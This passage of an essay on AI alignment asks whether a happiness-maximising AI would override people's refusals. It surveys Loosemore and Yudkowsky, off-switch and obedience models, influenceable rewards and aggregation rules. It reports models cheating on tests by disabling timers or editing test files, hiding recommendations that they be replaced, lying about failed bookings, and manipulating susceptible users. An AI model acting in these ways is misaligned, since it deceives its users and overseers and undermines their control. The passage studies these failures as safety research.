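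4. If it goes ahead anyway, it must be treating its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
5. No AI could know that it was fallible, act as if it were infallible, and still reason well. It would have made similar blunders throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

The point about development comes from *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of Loosemore's paper. He expected that an AI with this flaw would notice the contradiction and help redesign itself as a "swarm relaxation intelligence", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single statement of a goal controls everything. He pointed out that nobody had built a rigidly logical AI of human ability, whereas about seven billion people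 already had the other kind of intelligence. But people often disregard what others want even when they know exactly what it is.

Loosemore also defended a safeguard that Yudkowsky had considered, "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought such checks were a very good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI would not first check whether they minded. He argued that Yudkowsky had assumed efficiency must come before everything else, and that a designer could easily rank it lower.

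The two men were describing different safeguards. An AI can manufacture satisfaction as easily as smiles, but it cannot get round a rule that it must ask people first and stop if they say no, provided the rule also applies to rewiring them. Loosemore's check could therefore work, but an AI that obeyed it would no longer be a happiness optimiser.

### What the protests tell the machine

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum post replying to Loosemore, denies that Yudkowsky's scenario needs an AI that thinks itself infallible. In the post's account, the AI hears the protests, believes them, and realises that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because its goal is still the one they gave it, which is to make people happy rather than to do what they want.

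In the discussion below the post, another contributor suggested that "goal infallibility" would be a better name for what Loosemore had in mind. If programmers tell an AI to make people's brain chemistry resemble a set of recorded examples, it may accept correction about the chemistry or about the best way to produce a match, but arguments about human rights or true happiness are not relevant to either question.

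Loosemore answered that his critics were repeating the claim he had refuted. He said he meant an AI that knows its plan results from bad programming but whose programming compels it to carry on. Such an AI need not believe anything false. It can know that its programmers did not want the drip and install it anyway, and it would contradict itself only if its goal were to do what they wanted.

He also conceded that some planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour his opponents described. He doubted only that an AI built on them could learn enough to outwit humanity. But an unwanted goal does not hinder learning as a false belief does. A machine that is wrong about the strength of steel will build bridges that collapse, but a machine with an unwanted goal needs accurate beliefs about steel and people to achieve it. Such a machine may also behave very well while it is weak, as Yudkowsky warned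 Hibbard in 2003.

Loosemore's argument does hold for an AI that treats its goal as a guess about what its designers meant. Suppose the AI thinks that by happiness they meant either pleasure or a life that the person would call good. Electrodes in the brain score 100 on the first meaning and 0 on the second, while ordinary help with housing, health and company scores 60 on both. If *p* is the probability that the designers meant pleasure, the electrodes have an expected score of 100*p*, so the AI chooses them only when *p* is above 0.6. If *p* starts at 0.9 but people's protests lower it to 0.2, the electrodes' expected score falls from 90 to 20 and the AI chooses ordinary help.

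An AI with a fixed definition of happiness as pleasure in effect sets *p* to 1, and no evidence can lower a probability of 1. The protests can still change its estimate of how much people will enjoy the electrodes. To get the more cautious AI, designers must make it treat protests as evidence about its goal before it is intelligent enough to explain how to do so.

### Three ways of giving an AI its goal

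Programmers who write an objective by hand may mean "make people happy", but the AI follows the formula they wrote, which might count smiles or measure activity in the brain's hedonic hotspots. People's protests then don't show that the AI reasoned badly, because it has correctly worked out which action gives the formula its highest value. A commenter on Loosemore's longer paper called such a formula B001. The AI might realise that its programmers would have preferred another formula, B002, but nothing in B001 gives it a reason to switch. Loosemore replied that this assumed what his paper disputed, since he was writing about the mismatch between the code and the ordinary meaning of benevolence. That mismatch is real, but it is between what the programmers meant and what they wrote, and the AI's own reasoning can still be consistent.

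With a learned reward, an AI may learn accurately what people mean by happiness, use that knowledge to predict them, and still pursue something else. It might pursue a concept of happiness that agrees with theirs in every training situation but also includes the electrodes. Or it might pursue only a mixture of other things that happened to please people during training. Understanding the word better would not correct either fault. Loosemore assumed that a serious fault would become apparent during development, but these faults may stay hidden as long as the AI's circumstances resemble its training. OpenAI's standard evaluations missed a much simpler fault. When a fault does appear, Loosemore's optimism is more reasonable, because people can change the training, as Hibbard intended.

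His argument is most convincing for a language model that receives its instructions in plain words. Such a model has a sentence to interpret, and people's protests are good evidence of what it means. It has also learned from human writing how people use the word "happy", so it would be unlikely to suggest electrodes and could explain what was wrong with them. Crude misreadings of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2006 are therefore less likely in systems trained on human language. The argument still assumes that a system will drop a plan once it recognises that the plan goes against the instruction, but researchers can test that assumption on existing models.

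### Models that know the intention and act against it

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program switched off a function that the scoring software needed to time it properly, then returned the correct answer, which it had found in the software's memory. When METR asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten.

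In another task, METR gave o3 added instructions, such as to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

METR compares this with an older AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That system exploited the scoring, but it knew nothing about boats or races and could not have known what its designers wanted. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for o3's cheating. METR allows that a model might see such tasks as games where unconventional solutions are welcome, and on some of them o3 consistently said it had done what the user intended. Cheating was rare in METR's larger collection of tasks, at 0.7 percent of runs, but o3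 eventually cheated in every run of one task from a different collection.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, with 20 small programming tasks that no model could complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. A model counted as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the faulty test.

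Five models each attempted every task under six conditions, for 600 attempts in all. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95 percent of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27 percent of the time. Earlier in the study, Ozer and Nti described workplace dilemmas to seven models and asked what they would do. Answering as themselves, the models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol never chose one.

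Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification took priority if a test contradicted it. They ran 280 more attempts with seven models and found no cheating. Loosemore could fairly cite this result. The original instructions conflicted, so some of the cheating may have been a guess about which requirement mattered more. This does not explain why the models so often failed to mention the conflict, since a programmer who honestly thought the tests came first would normally mention it.

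Clear instructions have not always worked so well. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted shortcuts in word games and puzzles, such as a hidden file containing the solution. An explicit ban in the prompt reduced cheating in all five models they tested it on, but none stopped altogether. In a comparison of 12 models, the average rate of cheating ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. These figures may include some innocent curiosity, because the researchers counted any opening of the solution file as cheating.

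Training may explain part of the gap between what models recognise and what they do. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, an email assistant could hide a message recommending that the user replace the assistant. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason through problems. All four exploited the settings more often after this training, by between 32 and 170 percent. Part of the increase arose because some models had been too weak to cheat on the harder tasks before the training.

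The result also makes it harder to separate a learned reward from an instruction in plain words. A company trains a language model on rewards before anyone instructs it. That training can make the model tend to seek high scores, and its users' instructions only partly control that tendency.

The experiments contradict the assumption that a system will drop a plan once it sees that the plan goes against its instructions. However, nobody asked these models to maximise human happiness, and a model that cheats on a programming test might still refuse to drug anyone. The experiments also show that models can behave well, as the two Claude models did. Those two presumably noticed the faulty tests as the others did, so their training probably led them to respond differently.

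### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would come to care about what people want while working out its own goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from Bostrom's observation that programmers cannot write out a complex goal in full, so the AI will have to learn the details. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether a paperclip still counts when nobody is left to use it. But if the AI corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. Petersen answers that the AI can look for coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together without treating any of them as fixed.

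He then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. An AI with a coherent plan relies on its future versions to carry it out. Because software can copy itself and divide, there is no sharp line between a future version of the AI and a separate descendant that shares its goal. Petersen extends this relation backwards as well. The AI is related to its designers as its descendants are related to it, so the designers' intentions help to settle what its goal is. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, and an AI that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very like ethical reasoning. The paperclip machine would then make useful paperclips, and would leave people with paper to use them on.

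Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, since the philosopher Allan Gibbard described a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. He also admits that his argument does not cover an AI whose goal is so simple that the AI has nothing to learn about it. A happiness optimiser could be such an AI if its designers defined happiness as activity in a particular brain circuit.

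The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that an AI would adopt its designers' reasons for giving it a goal, since it could know exactly what those reasons were without sharing them. Similarly, a woman may know that her parents sent her to law school so that she would take over the family firm, and still decide to work elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such an AI in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, another page of the online material for their book. Their AI understands happiness completely but wants only to make tiny titanium cubes. They say that it only works out which actions lead to the most cubes, and is not trying and failing to work out what it should value.

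A happiness optimiser could understand people's refusals well without being any more motivated to respect them. Philosophers who think that moral knowledge motivates anyone who has it would deny that such a mind is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that being drawn to happiness is a fact about human minds, and that other minds need not share it.

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Michael Prinzing proposes giving an AI of roughly human ability the final goal of loving humanity. He does not expect intelligence to supply this goal, but the AI's understanding of love would deepen as it became more intelligent. He means the love found between close friends and family members, together with compassion for people in need. He cites research in which people found it contradictory to say that someone loved another person but did not care about that person's well-being for its own sake. The proposal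 resembles the one in Hibbard's 2001 column, except that the goal is love instead of happiness detected in faces and voices.

Prinzing says he assumes researchers have already solved the problem of teaching an AI such concepts. This sets aside many of Yudkowsky's doubts, including whether the AI would pursue love as people understand it or only something that looked like love during training. If the assumption holds, greater intelligence helps, because the AI has a reason to find out what love requires and act on the answer.

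Prinzing writes that "loving someone doesn't always mean giving her what she wants". His AI might refuse to give someone a house by the sea if it thought the house would be bad for her. He expects it to be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of a good life on anyone, because autonomy is an important part of well-being. He also thinks love rules out some acts, such as killing a healthy person and using the organs to save five others.

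How strongly the widow's refusal is protected depends on which of these reasons applies. If autonomy is only one part of her well-being, better company and easier days in the new flat could outweigh it, but they could not if love rules out moving her against her will. Her children love her and know that she wants to stay, yet they still have to decide whether her refusal is enough reason not to move her.

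## What happens when people refuse: overriding the wish or changing it

The widow's refusal can count as evidence about what would be good for her, which is how a happiness optimiser treats it, or as a limit on what anyone may do to her. These roles are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same decision, but they can lead to different ones when nobody doubts what would be good for the person. For example, doctors may be certain that a blood transfusion would save an adult who refuses it on religious grounds, yet in many countries the law forbids them to give it. They learn nothing new about her medical condition from her refusal, so it has force only as a limit on what they may do.

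A refusal treated as evidence also counts for less as the listener learns more. A superintelligence that could predict the widow's moods better than she could would learn almost nothing from her answer. If her refusal were a limit, the superintelligence would have to respect it just as her children would. But limits hold even when the person is badly mistaken, and somebody has to decide whether they cover a refusal by a small child or by someone in a panic.

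### When an AI has a reason to ask

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI that treats human decisions only as evidence would let people stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the action is worth to the person it serves. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

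The robot's only aim is the person's good. A person who always judged correctly would stop the robot only when its action was bad, so waiting for that person's decision could do no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then strictly better than the alternatives, provided the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose an act is worth +10 if it is good for someone and −20 if it is bad, and the person judges correctly 80 percent of the time. If *p* is the probability, in the AI's estimate, that the act is good, then

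value of acting = 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

value of asking = 0.8 × 10*p* − 0.2 × 20(1 − *p*)

because a person who is asked will allow 80 percent of the good acts and, by mistake, 20 percent of the bad ones. When *p* is 0.6, acting is worth −2 and asking is worth 3.2, so the AI asks. When *p* is 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and asking only 7.4, so the AI goes ahead without permission. Asking would still prevent some harm in this case, and that is worth 0.8. But the person would also turn down a fifth of the good acts, which costs 1.9.

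The AI stops asking once *p* passes about 0.89. This threshold depends on how well people judge. It rises to about 0.97 if they are right 95 percent of the time and falls to 0.75 if they are right only 60 percent of the time.

Overriding a person's wish is sometimes clearly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The researchers also prove that a robot that is certain of an action's value will let a person decide only if that person never errs.

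A happiness optimiser would treat adults who refuse something pleasant much like the toddler. The widow's refusal can change its forecast of how happy she would be in the flat, but it would still be certain that the move should be judged by her happiness. If she would be happier there and refuses anyway, it can only count her refusal as a mistake. Each mistake it counts lowers its estimate of human judgement, so it stops asking sooner. People who often turn down pleasures to keep a promise or stay sober would gradually teach it to ignore them.

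This problem is worse in the original model, because its imperfect people err mostly when little is at stake. They allow an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic they are. If β is 10, a person would refuse an action worth 100 about once in 22,000 times. Now suppose an AI offers everyone electrodes that it values at 100, and nearly everyone refuses. An AI with doubts about its goal would conclude that the electrodes are not worth 100. A happiness optimiser that is sure of the pleasure they give would have to conclude that people judge their own good worse than a coin toss would, since even the most erratic people in the model allow a good action at least half the time.

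Choices alone can't show which AI is right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that nobody can infer both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour without a normative assumption. A man who turns down a pleasure may be making a mistake, or he may care about something else. A happiness optimiser is built on the assumption that caring about something else is a mistake.

An AI with real doubts about its goal will not always ask either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it can learn about people's wishes in other ways, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can have a reason to overrule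 even a perfectly rational person if each sees only part of the situation. Suppose an AI detects a gas leak in the widow's kitchen and has no way to tell her. Her choice to stay there is reasonable given what she knows, but the AI still has a reason to overrule it.

Designers could make the AI less sure than its evidence warrants, so that it asks more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Even then, it would ask only because it expected the answer to be informative.

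### The case for disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, make the best case for letting a machine overrule people. They agree that a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

In the paper's model, a person gives a robot an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Each possible action has several features, and the person cares about some more than others. The person knows how much each feature matters to them, but the robot has to estimate this from all the orders it has received so far. It then takes the action that looks best for that person.

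Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and that it obeys every order itself only if the person never errs. Following the order is always one of the robot's options, so it departs from the order only when everything it has learned about the person points to something better. For example, a man who has asked for decaffeinated coffee every evening for a year may one night, half asleep, ask for regular coffee. A robot that takes his earlier requests into account will make him a better drink than one that considers only the latest.

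In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It got better results for its owner than an obedient robot did. Erratic people had the most to gain in the end, but they waited longer for the benefit because the robot learned less from their orders about what they wanted.

This is a good argument for overruling a person's order for the sake of what they want, but not for overruling what they want for the sake of their happiness. The robot in the model acts on whatever weights its owner gives to the features of an outcome, while a happiness optimiser would replace those weights with its own. The model also doesn't count being overruled as a harm unless it is one of the features the person cares about, as it would be for many people.

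Whether a robot does better by disobeying depends on how accurately it models what the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left out some features that people cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding features that people did not care about was much less harmful. The robot then obeyed more than it needed to, but it still did better than one that simply followed orders.

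A happiness optimiser resembles a robot that can represent only one feature of a person's options. Suppose the widow's house gives her 5 units of happiness and 9 of independence, and the flat would give her 8 and 3. A robot that can represent both features will learn from her refusal to move that she gives independence more than half the weight of happiness, and it will leave her where she is. A robot that can represent only happiness will rank the flat higher at any positive weight, so it will learn nothing from her refusal about what she values, and it will move her. Milli and colleagues show that, in their model, a robot never follows an order that no set of weights could justify.

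They suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of people is incomplete. It obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model can account for each one on its own. If too many fail the check, it treats the model as incomplete and keeps obeying. In the simulations, when the model was missing features, a robot that ran this check did better than one that did not. When no features were missing, the two did equally well. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are much better.

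The check works because the robot treats an order it cannot explain as a sign that there is something it doesn't know. *The Veto Variable* recounts a warning from the researcher Ryan Carey that an AI with the wrong starting assumptions about people's values or rationality can keep resisting correction even when its designers built it to be uncertain. A happiness optimiser would start with one such assumption and have no reason to revise it.

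### The humanoids' cure for unhappiness

People resent being overruled, and their resentment lowers the total that a happiness optimiser is trying to raise. Suppose the widow's happiness is 5 in her house, 6 in the flat if she goes there against her will, and 8 in the flat if she is glad to go. The system gains one unit by overriding her and three by changing her mind, and its goal does not restrict how it changes her mind.

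In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, machines both override people's wishes and change them. Underhill sells household robots in a small town. Humanoids arrive from another planet and offer their services. Their directive, which Hibbard and Muehlhauser later discussed, is to serve, obey and protect people. They take over all the work and then forbid anything that might cause an injury. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the humanoids.

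Sledge, the old man who lodges with the family, invented the humanoids and tries to destroy the machine that controls them. He fails, and the humanoids operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill, who is afraid of the same operation, assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy.

The humanoids' purpose is to protect people, so they are not strictly happiness optimisers, but they treat unhappiness as a medical fault. Sledge is sincerely content and would say so if asked. Underhill also claims to be happy, but he is lying. A better measure of happiness would have exposed his fear, and the humanoids would presumably have operated on him as well.

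### An objective that rewards changing people

Nobody in the story told the humanoids to change people's minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an ordinary objective can reward an AI for doing this without anyone intending it. In standard reinforcement learning models, a person evaluates events in one fixed way. In the paper's model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions can change, partly because of what the AI does, and the person can value the same event differently after the change.

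Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and would rate the first exposure at −100. That exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone is worth zero, an AI that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them breaks even after two steps and gains from the third onwards. It therefore converts him against his initial wishes.

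Carroll and colleagues note the appeal of this objective, which can sound like maximising happiness as a person experiences it at each moment. It comes close to what a happiness optimiser does when it measures felt happiness. With a discounted sum, the total for converting Bob is

−100 + 100(γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5. At a γ of 0.9 it is 800. Hibbard wanted long-term happiness to weigh heavily, and a high γ does steer an AI away from pleasures that fade. It also makes a lasting change in a person more profitable. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people with two possible ways of evaluating things. If the average reward after an irreversible change is higher than anything the AI could achieve without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change.

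A short horizon does not solve the problem, because some kinds of influence bring immediate rewards. Clickbait gets attention today but reduces trust later, so a system with a short horizon uses it when one with a longer horizon might avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
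| The person at each moment | The AI turns people into versions of themselves who are easier to please |
| The person at the end | The same, and earlier objections carry no weight at all |
| The person at the start | The AI holds people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help them improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
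| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, remain |
| One version of the person that designers trust | Designers have to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become | The AI may act only if none of them would be worse off, which often rules out acting |

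Counting only a person's initial judgement can lead to bad results, even though it looks like respect for their expressed wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. If his AI motivates him to become one, he will hate the life, and an AI that follows his original ambition will keep encouraging him however miserable he is.

Refusals can also conflict over time. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her unhealthy food even if she asks for it. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An AI that treats refusals as limits still needs a rule for whether her earlier or later instruction sets the limit. An AI that maximises her future satisfaction can more simply soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys the fast food without guilt.

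Bob's numbers would also fit a man who finds his first piano lessons miserable and later loves to play. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. The person's scores before and after a change are therefore not enough to determine whether it was acceptable.

More recent papers apply the same concern to personalised AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises work on how recommender systems gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system gradually puts its own objectives into its users' wishes and then appears to serve those wishes. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*,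 Ruan (2026) argues that if a system has helped to create the wants it satisfies, people's choices are no longer the independent evidence of their welfare that economists often take them to be.

### Models that learned to manipulate users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn to influence people if training rewarded them for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones from the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

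The conversations covered four kinds of situation:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again.
- A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and wants advice.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

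Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence when users rewarded it. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of the trip. The adviser left out the risks of smoking, which made users more likely to try it. In the simulation, those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this last setting unrealistic, but it comes closest of the four to changing what someone wants in order to please them afterwards.

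They then made most of the therapy users resistant, so that these users gave good ratings only to good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and manipulate them, while behaving properly with the other 98 percent. Treating the two groups differently earns the most good ratings, because it can please all of 100 users, while being honest with everyone would please 98 and manipulating everyone would please 2.

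Selective manipulation is also hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on those tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead.

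The researchers also let one of the therapy models reason privately before answering. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often accepted deceiving users for their supposed benefit. The feedback training had rewarded only ratings, so it cannot have selected for concern for users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it does show that a model can manipulate users while describing this as care for them.

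These users were simulated, and the researchers had written the susceptible ones to be gullible or dependent, though the targeting persisted when the descriptions left this out. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which real people in the United States, Britain and India interacted with models on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how far people's beliefs and decisions change. The distinction is useful because manipulative tactics can fail, and honest argument can also change people's minds.

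Saying goodbye to a chatbot is a small refusal, and some commercial products resist it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used GPT-4o to play users who chatted with companion apps and then said they were leaving. The study sorted the manipulative replies into six types, including replies that implied leaving would hurt the chatbot and replies that pressed the user with questions to keep the conversation going.

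*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where some users repeatedly asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner.

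In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what users want in the long run, but also that many people may like to defer to someone else. Ratings were below average for some kinds of conversation in which the harm appeared to have already happened. A few users sent messages the AI had written and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

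### Why later approval is weak evidence

Those users could regret what had happened because they still had their earlier standards. If a system changed the standards as well, its users would express no regret. Philosophers discuss a milder version of this as adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what is available to them. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox is no longer frustrated, but only because he has stopped wanting the grapes. People who grow up without any chance of an education may likewise say they never wanted one.

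Some adaptation is sensible. A runner who injures a knee and learns to love swimming has not deceived herself, and the philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing when the person endorses them. An AI can also exploit adaptation without altering anyone's brain. If it sells the widow's house after moving her, she may come to prefer the flat because she can no longer go back. Her approval would mean more if she still owned the house and chose to stay in the flat.

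A person's later approval is weak evidence that a decision was right if the system could have secured that approval either way. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that moving the widow was right, and a year later she says she is glad. If people in her position say this 80 percent of the time after a good move and 30 percent of the time after a bad one, her approval raises the chance to about 73 percent. Now suppose a system worked on her until she approved, and that this succeeds 99 percent of the time after a good move and 98 percent of the time after a bad one. Her approval then leaves the chance at about 50 percent, though she may be just as sincere as in the first case.

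Later approval is sometimes evidence that overriding a refusal was right. If a man refuses treatment during a severe depression, is treated anyway and is grateful after he recovers, his gratitude gives his doctors some reason to think they were right, partly because they chose the treatment to help him recover and not to make him grateful. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, distinguishes legitimate changes from ones that an AI should perhaps ignore. It gives more weight to preferences that people form after deliberating over all the information they have. By that standard, the widow's change of heart would count for more if she had visited the flat, talked to the neighbours and thought it over than if a system had dimmed her memories of the house.

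Designers who cannot define legitimate influence might still limit how much an AI influences people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's preferences under an AI's influence with how they would probably have developed otherwise, and limiting both the total difference and how fast it grows. A speed limit alone would not be enough, because a system that moved someone one point a month on a 100-point scale could take them from one end to the other in a little over eight years. The comparison is also hard to make for people who have used AI since childhood, because nobody can observe who they would have been without it. A strict limit would also rule out some good influence, such as successful therapy.

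*Position* (2026) argues for language models that serve users' well-being. It responds to the objection that this invites paternalism by proposing that users choose how far a model may push back against them, see its reasons, and be able to override it or turn the setting down. It concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism. The power to override the model protects people only if the model is forbidden to talk them out of using it. Without that restriction, a happiness optimiser could remove any wish that stood in the way of greater total happiness, including the wish for children.

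## How adding up happiness can count against new births

The instruction to make humans happy does not specify whether it covers only people alive today or also people born later, and perhaps the dead. An AI that affects more than one person also needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines many people's happiness into one number. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding up numbers that describe different people's subjective values. He adds them anyway, because a powerful AI that could serve only one person's values would make that person a dictator. Each person scores a possible future between 0 and 1, and he compares this scoring to the principle of one person, one vote.

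### Five aggregation rules

Designers could choose among many formulas, and these five are enough to show how much depends on the choice:

- **Total:** add up everyone's happiness, including that of people born later.
- **Average:** divide the total by the number of people.
- **Existing people only:** add up the happiness of the people alive when the AI makes its decision.
- **Least unhappiness:** add up everyone's suffering and make the sum as small as possible, ignoring happiness.
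- **Every human is happy:** check whether each person's happiness is above a line that the designers have drawn.

While the number of people stays the same, the total and average rules rank actions the same way, since whatever raises the total also raises the average. The rankings can differ when an action changes the number of people. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. An AI could raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. Under the average rule, it would always help the existing people, because no number of new people at 1.5 can lift the average above 1.5. Under the total rule, it would create new people if it could create about seven billion or more.

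The average rule also gives no score for an empty world, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Tarsney and Thomas set such worlds aside for this reason. Programmers who used the rule would have to choose a score for such a world themselves.

"Every human is happy" is true of an empty world, because it means only that no human is unhappy. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, repeat Yampolskiy's example of an AI that kills everyone on the grounds that "with zero people around all of them are happy". Even if the AI never considers an empty world, the rule favours small populations, because each birth adds a person who might fall below the line. If the AI can keep each person above the line with a probability of 99.9 percent, it has a 99 percent chance of keeping all of them there in a population of ten, but only a 37 percent chance in a population of a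 thousand.

### Ten people and one child

Suppose a community has ten members, each with a happiness of 6, on a scale where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A couple among them want a child, whose happiness would be 5. Raising the child would lower the ten members' combined happiness by 0.5, after counting the pleasure the child gives them. If the AI denied the couple a child, their grief would lower their combined happiness by 2. The AI could also deny them the child and then remove their longing for one, which would leave all ten members at 6.

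To apply the least-unhappiness rule, suppose that the child's 5 is 6 units of happiness minus 1 of suffering, and that the others' losses are also suffering.

| | Child born | Child denied | Child denied, longing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 5.86 | 5.80 | 6.00 |
| Existing people's happiness | 59.5 | 58 | 60 |
| Total happiness | 64.5 | 58 | 60 |
| Unhappiness | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

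If the AI cannot change what the couple want, all four rules favour letting them have the child, because their grief at being refused would do more damage than the child's needs. If it can remove their longing, only the total rule still favours the birth. The couple's wish had protected them only because denying it would hurt them, and the AI can now deny it without causing pain.

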